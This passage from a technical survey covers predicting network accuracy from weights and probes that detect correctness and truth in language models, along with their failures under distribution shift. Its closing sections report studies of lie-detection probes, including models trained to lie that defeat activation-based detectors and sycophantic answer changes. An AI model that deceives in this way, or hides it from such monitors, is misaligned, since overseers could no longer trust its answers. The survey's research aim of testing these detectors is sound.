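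The type of shift matters more. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the same ten classes, the relation between compression and accuracy no longer held. They used each network's own readout, since the classes were unchanged. Accuracy on clean test images was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones, though it didn't always predict it well.

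## Predicting a model's accuracy from its weights

A regression can also predict a model's accuracy from its weights alone, after being fitted to a model zoo in which each trained network is one data point. The accuracies in the zoo were all measured on one test distribution, so the regression predicts accuracy only on that distribution.

### Seven statistics per layer

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, 30,000 each on greyscale images from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every network had three convolutional layers with 16 filters each and a final linear layer, with 4,970 parameters in total. They randomly varied the training settings, including the optimiser, the learning rate and the share of training images used. Each network trained for 86 epochs, even if it wasn't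 learning.

The most useful input was a summary of each layer by seven numbers: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Unterthiner and colleagues computed these separately for the weights and the biases (the constants added to each unit's sum) of all four layers, which gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network. They fitted three kinds of predictor on 15,000 networks per dataset and tested them on the rest. The linear one passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid to keep the prediction between 0 and 1. These are the R² values for CIFAR-10:

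| Input to the predictor | Linear | Boosted decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,970 parameters | 0.662 | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| Parameters of the last layer | 0.707 | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| Seven statistics of the whole network | 0.186 | 0.914 | 0.897 |
| Seven statistics per layer | 0.727 | 0.984 | 0.980 |

The paper's headline figure, an R² above 0.98, comes from the boosted trees. They reached 0.986 to 0.993 on the other three datasets. The linear predictor did much worse with the same 56 statistics, so their relation to accuracy is largely nonlinear.

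A high R² is also easier to reach in this zoo than it sounds, because many of the networks did no better than chance. Suppose half the networks have an accuracy of exactly 10% and the other half average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A predictor that only distinguishes the two halves would have an R² of 0.97. Failed runs can be simple to identify. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or the similar optimiser RMSProp, the largest last-layer bias was below 0.1 in all the networks near chance and above 0.1 in all the others.

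The weights may also reveal how the model was trained, which is a good predictor of accuracy. Boosted trees given seven training settings and no weights had an R² of 0.934 on CIFAR-10. No single setting was enough, and the learning rate alone gave an R² of 0.015.

As with activation probes, related examples have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Unterthiner and colleagues trained one network per combination of settings for this reason. In an earlier collection with three random seeds per combination, the gap between training and test accuracy had a variance of about 10⁻⁵ between seeds and 10⁻³ across all networks, so a predictor could do well by matching a network to a near-copy in its training data. The thesis *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, 2024) describes zoos with more than 3.8 million saved states of 50,360 networks. Saved states of the same network are closely related,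 so they also have to stay on the same side of the split.

### Other datasets and larger networks

Unterthiner and colleagues also applied the boosted trees, unchanged, to networks trained on a different dataset. The predicted accuracies were often far off, since most MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate while the best CIFAR-10 network in that test reached 55%. The trees were better at ranking the networks. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was between 0.85 and 0.93 on the dataset used for fitting and between 0.60 and 0.80 on the others. Without ties, a τ of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order.

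The results were weaker on larger networks. Unterthiner and colleagues used a predictor fitted on the small networks to rank 216 ResNets with 32 layers, trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. The predictor used only the 14 statistics of the last layer, because these exist for any architecture. For the three widths of ResNet, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. Ranking the ResNets by their training accuracy instead gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64.

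The predictions agreed slightly better with the ResNets' training accuracy than with their test accuracy. None of the small networks overfitted, so their training and test accuracies were nearly the same, and fitting a predictor on them could not teach it the difference. This limits what the result shows about generalisation. The predictor can detect successful training, but a network large enough to memorise its training data can train successfully and still be inaccurate on new data.

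### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and this output:

output = 3 · max(0, 2x) + 1 · max(0, −x)

Listing the two incoming weights and then the two outgoing ones gives (2, −1, 3, 1). If the neurons swap places, the list becomes (−1, 2, 1, 3), but the output is the same for every x. A linear model that predicts accuracy as 0.5 plus 0.1 times the first weight would predict 70% for the first list and 40% for the second, although both describe the same function.

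Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, a paper that the thesis builds on, give the general rule. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons of layer l, the network's outputs stay the same under the change

Wˡ → P Wˡ,  bˡ → P bˡ,  Wˡ⁺¹ → Wˡ⁺¹ Pᵀ

where W and b are the weights and biases. A layer with n neurons has n! orderings, and the numbers for different layers multiply. Three layers of 16 filters, as in the small networks above, have about 10⁴⁰ equivalent versions.

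A linear model gives the same prediction for all these reorderings of the neurons only if it assigns equal coefficients to interchangeable weights. Its prediction then depends only on the sum of those weights. The seven statistics keep more information because they include each layer's variance and percentiles as well as its mean, and reordering the neurons changes none of them. They are still sensitive to the rescaling used in the objection to flatness measures. That rescaling can change a layer's variance a hundredfold without changing the function.

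The other solution is to align the networks first, by reordering each network's neurons so that its weights are as close as possible to those of a reference network. The available methods have limits. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that one method, weight matching, depends mainly on the large weights and can align the lower layers earlier in training than the higher ones.

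### Testing the predictor on altered networks

Schürholt's thesis tests how well a linear predictor works on networks that differ from those it was fitted on. The networks were small and medium CNNs and ResNet-18s, and within each group they differed only in their random seed. Schürholt aligned the training networks, fitted linear probes to predict test accuracy from the weights, and applied the probes unchanged to aligned networks, unaligned networks, randomly permuted copies of the training networks, and networks with noise added to their weights.

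With raw weights as input, the probe's R² was above 0.9 on aligned networks, though lower for harder tasks and larger networks. When the same probe was applied without refitting to unaligned or permuted networks, R² dropped sharply, in many cases to far below zero. The permuted copies are the clearest case, because they compute exactly the same functions as the networks the probe was fitted on. A linear model fitted on unaligned networks can learn coefficients that depend less on the order of the neurons, which may be why Unterthiner and colleagues' linear predictor still reached 0.662 on raw parameters.

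Under noise, the raw-weight predictors collapsed beyond a certain noise level, which was lower for larger networks and harder tasks. Schürholt then repeated the tests with layer statistics as input:

| Networks | Aligned | Not aligned | Permuted | Noise, r = 0.1 | Noise, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.972 | −0.119 |
| SVHN, small CNN | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.955 | −2.302 |
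| CIFAR-10, medium CNN | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.546 | −9.811 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.546 | −9.811 |

Permutation leaves the statistics unchanged, as it must, but noise does not. The last two rows agree to three decimal places in every column but one, including both noise levels. Architectures of such different sizes are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, and a copying mistake seems the most likely explanation. The ResNet-18 row is therefore poor evidence about noise in larger networks.

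Schürholt calls r the relative noise ratio, but the printed formula is W + r · N(0, 1), which doesn't scale the noise to the weights. Either way, independent noise raises a layer's variance by an amount proportional to r². If the noise is relative to the layer's standard deviation, the increase is 1% at r = 0.1 and 9% at r = 0.3. Even these increases can matter, because networks that differ only in their seed may have very similar variances. Suppose the variance determines accuracy exactly and has a standard deviation of 3% across networks. The noise then shifts every prediction by a third of a standard deviation at r = 0.1, which lowers R² to 0.89, and by three standard deviations at r = 0.3, which lowers it to −8. In both cases, the predictions still rank the networks correctly.

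The published figures fit this explanation reasonably well. An offset proportional to r² makes the loss in R² proportional to r⁴, so tripling r should multiply the loss by 81. The actual factor was about 65 on MNIST, 100 on SVHN and 25 on CIFAR-10. If an offset is the main problem, refitting the predictor on noisy networks would recover most of the loss, and rank correlation would fall only slightly even without refitting. Schürholt reports only R² for the original predictors.

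### Which accuracy the noisy networks were given

Noise changes a network's accuracy as well as its weights. In describing the experiment, Schürholt doesn't say whether the noisy networks' accuracies were measured again or carried over from the clean networks, and the meaning of the result depends on which was done.

Suppose four clean networks have accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and noise lowers each by 20 points. One predictor still gives the original accuracies after the noise is added, while another predicts the new ones exactly.

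| | R² with the old accuracies | R² with accuracies measured again |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that ignores the noise | 1 | −11.8 |
| Predictor that detects the damage | −11.8 | 1 |

If the test uses accuracies measured before the noise was added, it measures whether a network's original accuracy can be predicted from a corrupted copy of its weights. Even a predictor that correctly lowered its estimates for the damaged networks might then get a strongly negative R². If the accuracies were measured again after the noise was added, a negative R² means that the predictor can't estimate how accurate the noisy networks are now. The new accuracies may also be closer together, particularly if the noise reduces most networks to guessing, and that alone would lower R².

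Neither version measures how much information the noise destroyed inside the networks. That requires refitting a probe on the networks' activations after the noise is added. The R² in Schürholt's table can fall sharply even when every network still classifies its images well, and it could stay high even if they all fail.

### Distribution shift between networks

Noise is one way the networks at test time can differ from those used for fitting. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) define distribution shift in weight space as this kind of difference. The inputs are whole networks, and the shift can come from a different learning rate, training length or fine-tuning method. They study an add-on to a language model that describes in words what the model learned in fine-tuning, so the target is a task description rather than an accuracy.

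To make the add-on more robust, they average the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and use the averages as extra training examples. One test varied the rank of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix (the rank sets the size of the addition). After the add-on was trained on rank-1 models, another model graded its descriptions at an average of 3.95 out of 5 for new rank-1 models and 3.89 for rank-64 models. Adding the averaged models to the training set raised these grades to 4.24 and 4.19, so in this test the gain was about the same with and without the shift. In tests with other learning rates and training lengths, the add-on improved faster with the number of training models when the averages were included.

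Many public models start from the same pretrained network. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, use this by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones:

Δ = W − W_pre

The method then predicts which classes a model was fine-tuned on. For ResNets, accuracy rose from 91.1% with the raw weights to 96.8% after subtracting the pretrained weights, and to 97.3% when the method learned what to subtract. For networks based on DINO, accuracy was 77.9% with or without subtracting the pretrained weights.

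Subtracting the same matrix from every network would not change the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, because it changes v · W + a only by a constant, which the intercept a can absorb. The improvement must therefore come from how the nonlinear part of the predictor trains. The task also differs from accuracy prediction, because the training classes determine the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, while two models can be equally accurate after moving in quite different directions.

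Another way to deal with permutation is to learn a summary of the weights. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth trained an encoder to compress a network's weights into a short vector, then fitted a linear probe to predict accuracy from that vector. In a toy zoo of 100-parameter networks, the probe reached an R² of 0.689 when the encoder learned only to reconstruct the weights. R² rose to 0.902 when the encoder also learned to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same network, including permuted ones.

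### Feeding inputs through the network

The most accurate recent methods avoid permutation by running the network. They feed it a fixed set of inputs and predict its accuracy from the responses. Papers on these methods call each *input* a "probe", which has nothing to do with a linear classifier on activations. "Query input" is a clearer name. With query inputs p₁ to p_k, the prediction is

predicted accuracy = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(p_k))

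where f is the network and C is a predictor, usually a small neural network. Reordering hidden neurons doesn't change f, so it can't change the prediction.

*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) presents ProbeGen, which learns the query inputs together with C. It generates all the query inputs with a shared stack of linear layers, which reduces overfitting. The "linear" in the title refers to this generator; C itself has six layers and is nonlinear. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with HiddenProbe, which also records the activations of every hidden layer.

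| Kendall's τ for predicted accuracy | CIFAR-10, one architecture | CIFAR-10, mixed architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs, which treats the network as a graph of neurons | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| 128 query inputs, learned directly | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.965 | 0.940 |

Query inputs help most when the architectures vary. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) points out that some methods that process weights can't be used on mixed architectures, because they require every network to have the same number and width of layers. The difference between HiddenProbe and ProbeGen on the mixed architectures is about the size of its standard error, but it was much larger on SVHN (0.957 against 0.873).

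Kahana and colleagues also tried random synthetic images of overlapping shapes as query inputs, and these worked about as well as query inputs learned without the generator. They then gave the predictor only the entropy of the network's output for each query input, which is low when the network is confident. This predictor reached a τ of 0.877 on the mixed architectures, well above the one that used layer statistics. Accurate networks in this zoo are therefore also confident, even on meaningless images. But multiplying a network's readout by ten makes it more confident without changing any of its answers, so a predictor that relies on entropy would probably overestimate its accuracy.

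Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for smooth activation functions such as tanh, 2q + 1 generic query inputs are enough to identify the function of a network with q parameters. For a network with 4,970 parameters, that is 9,941 inputs, far more than the 128 commonly used. If the hidden activations are also available, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough. This holds for almost all fully connected networks whose activation function is smooth and never takes the same value twice.

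For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, no finite number of query inputs is enough. Three hidden neurons can produce a function that is zero except for a narrow bump, and adding a bump that falls between the query inputs leaves every response unchanged. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If enough query inputs are drawn at random from a distribution, networks that agree on all of them will probably be close on average over that distribution. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different distribution, which may include inputs where the bumps lie.

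### Predicting accuracy under shift

One 2026 method does aim at shifted data. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extract a circuit for each class, meaning the small part of the network that produces its answers for that class. They compare the circuits between two domains, such as photographs and sketches. With S_ij as the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and class j in the other, and c classes, the score is

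score = (1/c) Σᵢ S_ii − [1/(c(c − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

A high score means that each class keeps its own circuit across domains. Across 48 networks on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a domain left out of training, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between activations.

Circuits are defined for a domain, so the score requires more than one domain to compare, even if the target domain isn't among them, although the paper describes this as prediction from weights alone. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking two networks wrongly by their *score* is at most σ²/(M m²), where m is the average difference between their scores, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across domains, and M is the number of domains sampled. PACS has only four domains. With M = 3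 and σ twice as large as m, the upper limit is 133%, so it doesn't constrain the chance of error.

Predicting accuracy from the scores assumes that a network with higher accuracy under shift always has a higher average score. The experiments check this assumption, and the correlation of 0.88 is evidence that it is roughly true for these networks. However, the 48 networks range from simple fully connected ones to vision transformers, so some of the correlation may come from differences between architectures, which would be easy to rank without any circuits.

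A more direct approach is to label the zoo with accuracies from the shifted setting. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) does this for reinforcement-learning agents. It scores each agent in environments the agent was not trained in, then trains a convolutional network to predict the score from the agent's weights. The network can rank new agents without running them, but training it requires running many other agents in the new environments first.

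### When test data are available

Anyone with labelled test data can measure a network's accuracy directly by running the network on them. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that held-out data would be a very strong baseline, and say that their main aim is to understand training. Suppose the accuracies in a zoo have a standard deviation of 15 points. Testing each network on 1,000 labelled images then gives a standard error of at most about 1.6 points, and so an R² of about 0.99. The boosted trees reached about the same R², but needed 15,000 trained networks for fitting.

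A weight-based predictor is more useful when the data are private or unknown, or when there are too many networks to test. It can also help with a network that doesn't exist yet. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) predicts the final accuracy of a network that is still training, so that unpromising runs can stop early. The network's current test accuracy is only a partial substitute for this prediction.

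Most of the evidence comes from very small networks. Sarangi and colleagues also tested small transformers, where HiddenProbe had a τ of 0.920 on MNIST and 0.916 on news articles, compared with 0.881 and 0.841 for layer statistics. They leave language models of ordinary size to future work. ProbeGen has to compute gradients through every network in the zoo, a computation Kahana and colleagues compare to training such a model, and it requires outputs that mean the same thing in every network. Shin and colleagues work with full-size pretrained networks by reading a single layer, but they predict training classes, not accuracy. The clearest test of predicting accuracy across a jump in size is still the one on the 216 ResNets, where the predictor ranked networks better than chance but much worse than their training accuracy did.

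## Probes for correctness and uncertainty in language models

A probe on a language model can predict something the model doesn't output directly, such as whether the model's answer is correct. Users could then double-check the answers to which the probe gives low scores. Researchers also fit probes to predict whether a statement the model reads is true. These two targets need different labels. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whichever model reads it. But if two models are asked for the capital and one answers "Canberra" while the other answers "Sydney", the question is labelled "correct" for the first model and "incorrect" for the second.

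The labelled examples always come from particular tasks, such as trivia or summarisation, while users want a probe that works on other tasks too.

### Collecting and grading the answers

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to find out how well they carry over to new datasets. Their standard procedure was:

1. Let the model answer questions that have reference answers.
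2. Grade each answer against its reference.
3. Take the representations of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) at the model's middle layer and average them.
4. Fit a probe on 1,800 answers to predict the grade from this average.
5. Test the probe on up to 2,000 answers from the test dataset.

Their standard probe was a small nonlinear network with four layers, although they also tested linear ones.

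A program can grade an answer that is a name or a number by checking for an exact match. Longer answers need a more flexible grader. Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether an answer is factually consistent with the reference, but they also used GPT-5 as a judge.

They measured success by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To calculate it, a researcher discards answers one at a time, starting with the least certain, and tracks the average grade of those that remain:

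PRR = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Suppose two of four answers are right, and the probe's order from least to most certain is wrong, right, wrong, right. The average grade is 0.5 for all four answers, then 0.67, 0.5 and 1 as the least certain answers are discarded one at a time. The mean of these four averages is 0.67. Perfect order would give 0.79 and random order 0.5, so the PRR is 0.57. A PRR of 0 means the probe's order is no better than chance.

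The baseline was the probability the model gave to its whole answer. This baseline needs no labelled examples, so it has no training data that could differ from the test data.

### Testing on other datasets and tasks

The main experiments used two mid-sized models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. Answers average about two words in three of the test sets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) and about 37 words in the other three (the biomedical question set PubmedQA and the news summarisation sets XSum and CNN/DailyMail).

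Stacey and colleagues trained five kinds of probe for each test set. They trained the in-distribution probe on the same dataset as the test set, and the leave-one-out probe on 200 answers from each of nine other datasets, which covered both question answering and summarisation. The third probe used one other dataset for the same task. The last two used only data from the other task, drawn from either several datasets or one. For trivia, for example, these two probes were trained on summaries.

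| PRR by training data | Short answers, Llama | Short answers, Gemma | Long answers, Llama | Long answers, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
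| No probe, answer probability only | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the leave-one-out probe kept 73% of its in-distribution score for Llama and 60% for Gemma. Probes trained on several datasets from the other task kept just over half of theirs. The answer probability did better than all of these probes. Only one of the 11 trained methods beat it under any shift on short answers, by 0.59 to 0.57. That method used the answer probability too.

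Training a probe on a single dataset for the same task worked less well than training it on several datasets for a different task. Two datasets can therefore share a task name without being similar. The single question-answering dataset was MedQUAD, a set of medical questions that may have little in common with trivia.

The results for long answers depend heavily on the grader. Llama's leave-one-out score rose from 0.03 to 0.14 when GPT-5 judged the test answers. When GPT-5 also graded the training answers, the scores on PubmedQA were 0.69 in-distribution, 0.31 for leave-one-out and 0.46 for a different task. Part of the apparent failure may therefore come from poor labels. In a small check, AlignScore's agreement with one person's preferences, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full), was 0.84 on trivia but only 0.32 on XSum.

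The main results also come from one random seed. In a check on Llama with three datasets, the single-seed scores were 0.59 in-distribution, 0.36 for leave-one-out and 0.30 for a different task. The averages over five seeds were 0.58, 0.31 and 0.22, so scores may fall somewhat more under distribution shift than the main results suggest.

### What refitted probes recover

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness is still there after the shift, but that its relation to the representation has changed. They base this on linear probes, which still work when fitted and tested on the same dataset. They also fitted a strongly constrained linear regression on Llama's representations and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual grades:

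| Training data | SciQ | TriviaQA | PubmedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset (refitted) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out (carried over) | 0.46 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| Different task (carried over) | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.09 |

A constant offset would leave the ranking unchanged, so it can't explain these drops. The carried-over regression must weight the features in a way that doesn't suit the new dataset.

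However, the old weights can be wrong even if another direction works on both datasets, as in the earlier example with a core feature and a shortcut. The refitted regression may also rely on a cue specific to its own dataset. Its success would then show that the grades are predictable, but not that the model represents its own uncertainty.

### When correct answers look alike

Suppose a model gives a short answer when it knows a fact and a long, hedged one when it doesn't. On a trivia dataset, half of its answers are short, and 90% of the short answers and 10% of the long ones are correct. A probe that detects only length then predicts correctness with 90% accuracy. The table compares it with a probe that detects correctness and is 80% accurate on every dataset.

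| Held-out set, half short and half long answers | Short answers that are correct | Long answers that are correct | Length probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trivia dataset | 90% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| Another trivia dataset | 85% | 15% | 85% | 80% |
| Trivia, balanced by length | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Clinical questions that need an explanation | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

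The length probe looks better on both ordinary trivia sets because the length of the model's answers predicts correctness in the same way on both. The balanced set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers at each length, so length no longer predicts correctness and the probe's reliance on it shows. The length probe also scores low on the clinical questions, but they differ from trivia in many ways, so that result alone wouldn't identify the cause.

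Real datasets have similar patterns. On PubmedQA, Stacey and colleagues found that Llama answered either with just "yes" or "no" or with an explanation, and that AlignScore gave the bare answers low scores. Telling the two kinds of answer apart wasn't enough for a good PRR, so this cue can't explain all of the probe's success.

Rewording the questions can also show whether a probe relies on a shortcut. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" that separated its original examples almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of at least 0.9997. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for all five model architectures. Replacing individual words was enough to cause the drop. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used typos and unusual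 word order for the same purpose, since neither changes whether a statement is true.

### Choices that made the probes sturdier

Some choices that made little difference on familiar data mattered a lot under shift. Stacey and colleagues compared them on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA, averaging over Llama and Gemma:

| Probe | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe (nonlinear, middle layer) | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
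| Standard probe on the last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe, exact least-squares solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear probe, ridge regression | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

In most of the six models tested, probes on the middle layer held up better under distribution shift than probes on the last layer, although a later layer was best for Qwen-2.5-3B. Averaging over the answer's tokens also helped with larger shifts. Across the six models, probes that used this average scored 0.20 on a different task, compared with 0.08 for probes that used only the last token. The in-distribution scores were 0.59 and 0.57, so in-distribution tests alone would hardly reveal the difference.

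A linear probe trained by gradient descent transferred about as well as the nonlinear one. The exact least-squares solution probably did worse because it overfitted. Llama's representation has 4,096 numbers, so with 1,800 examples, least squares can usually reproduce every training grade exactly, including the mistaken ones. Stopping gradient descent early keeps the weights smaller, much as a penalty on their size would. Ridge regression, which uses such a penalty, recovered only part of the difference, perhaps because of the penalty's strength.

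Using four times as many training answers helped only slightly, raising Llama's leave-one-out score from 0.36 to 0.40 and its different-task score from 0.30 to 0.32.

Stacey and colleagues also combined the probe with the answer probability, giving the probe less weight for answers far from its training data. For Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 in-distribution and 0.61 for leave-one-out. Under the larger shifts it scored 0.57, the same as the answer probability alone, because the method no longer used the probe. The combination didn't help with long answers, for which the answer probability is no better than chance.

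### Is there a general truth direction?

A probe trained on one topic or task would transfer easily to others if the model represented truth along the same direction in all of them, but researchers dispute whether models do this. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two early methods for reading a model's beliefs and found that they failed to generalise "in very basic ways". For example, classifiers trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

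*How well do truth probes generalise?* reports more encouraging results for Llama-2-13b-chat. It tested about 1,500 linear probes, trained with eight fitting methods on 18 datasets that ranged from city locations to product reviews. Each probe's score on another dataset was its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes had an average score above 80%, and the best averaged 92.8%.

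This measure can give poor probes high scores when the best probe is weak. If the best probe reaches 60% on a two-choice dataset, guessing recovers 83% of its accuracy. In reply to a similar concern, the author said the reference accuracies seemed sensible, but hadn't published them.

A truth probe might also detect which statements are likely to appear in text. Negated statements help separate truth from likelihood. In a comment on the same post, a researcher who worked on some of the datasets reports a correlation of −0.63 between truth and likelihood for statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China". Truth probes in the largest Llama-2 model still often worked on these statements.

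### Why negation can reverse a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified form, the part of the representation that depends on truth is

τ t_G + τ p t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is one whose meaning reverses under negation. A simple probe fitted only on ordinary statements points along t_G + t_P. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement is

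(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe misclassifies every negated statement. A probe fitted on both affirmative and negated statements can use t_G alone and classify both correctly. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

The relative strength of the two directions depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes fitted on ordinary statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explained about 33%. In later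 layers t_G was stronger, and probes fitted on ordinary statements also worked on negated ones. Researchers who test different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation.

### Transfer between tasks

Some probes fitted on one task also work on a very different one. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on statements about cities. Its average AUROC was 0.96, and it rose to 1.0 when they prompted the model to judge whether the statement was correct.

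But probes can fail to transfer even within a single topic. A probe fitted on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities. Refitting on the five-city statements raised this to 0.82. Poulis and colleagues attribute such failures to the extra reasoning steps, but note that the statements also get longer.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, and found that the probe directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Accuracy also fell substantially when they trained on every task except the one they tested. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Orgad and colleagues had found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but not between qualitatively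 different ones.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these results by proposing that a model has some directions that work for many kinds of truth and others that work for only one. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie. A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on every one.

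Joint training can succeed without a shared direction, so its success is limited evidence for one. Suppose truth in domain A affects only the first of two features, while truth in domain B affects only the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) works on A and fails on B, but weights of (1, 1) work on both. The joint probe combines two separate signals, and it would fail on a third domain that used a third feature. Ying and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their steering results. Pushing a smaller model along the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while pushing it along most of the domain-specific directions strengthened that preference.

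Testing whether domains share a direction requires leaving a whole domain out of the probe's training data, as Azizian and colleagues did. Training on more varied data may help probes transfer between tasks. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets led to robust transfer.

Ying and colleagues also object to using the ordinary angle between probes as evidence. A large difference in weights hardly matters if the representations barely vary in that direction. Their alternative accounts for the covariance Σ of the test representations:

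similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the adjusted similarity is 91/109, or 0.83, because both probes depend mostly on the first feature. Across pairs of domains, the adjusted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. However, it can't forecast transfer without labels from the test domain, because w_B comes from a probe fitted on that domain.

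### Probes for deliberate lies

A truth probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give rather than which answer is true. If the two always agree in the training data, no in-distribution test can tell them apart, so the test set needs cases where they differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe that failed although truth was still linearly readable. A probe refitted on a mixture of contexts recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000 in the last layer.

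Training a model to lie creates an even harder test, because it changes the weights as well as the answers. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared models instructed to lie with 13 models trained to lie. For detectors that used activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on the instructed models to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 0.82, but Cooney notes that this is partly because he selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

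### What a practitioner can conclude

A probe that scores well on held-out answers from one dataset can rank similar answers from the same model, under the same prompt and grader. The score doesn't show whether the probe detects correctness or something that accompanies it, such as answer length. A balanced or paraphrased test set can rule out particular shortcuts. The probe should also perform better than the model's answer probability, or there is little reason to collect labels for it.

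If a probe works on several datasets of the same kind that were not used to train it, that is evidence that it will work on another dataset of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it will work on other tasks. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, a leave-one-out probe had already been trained on examples of the same task, so its score is a poor estimate of how it would do on a task missing from the training data. If a probe for trivia will also have to check summaries, it should be tested with every summarisation dataset left out of its training data.

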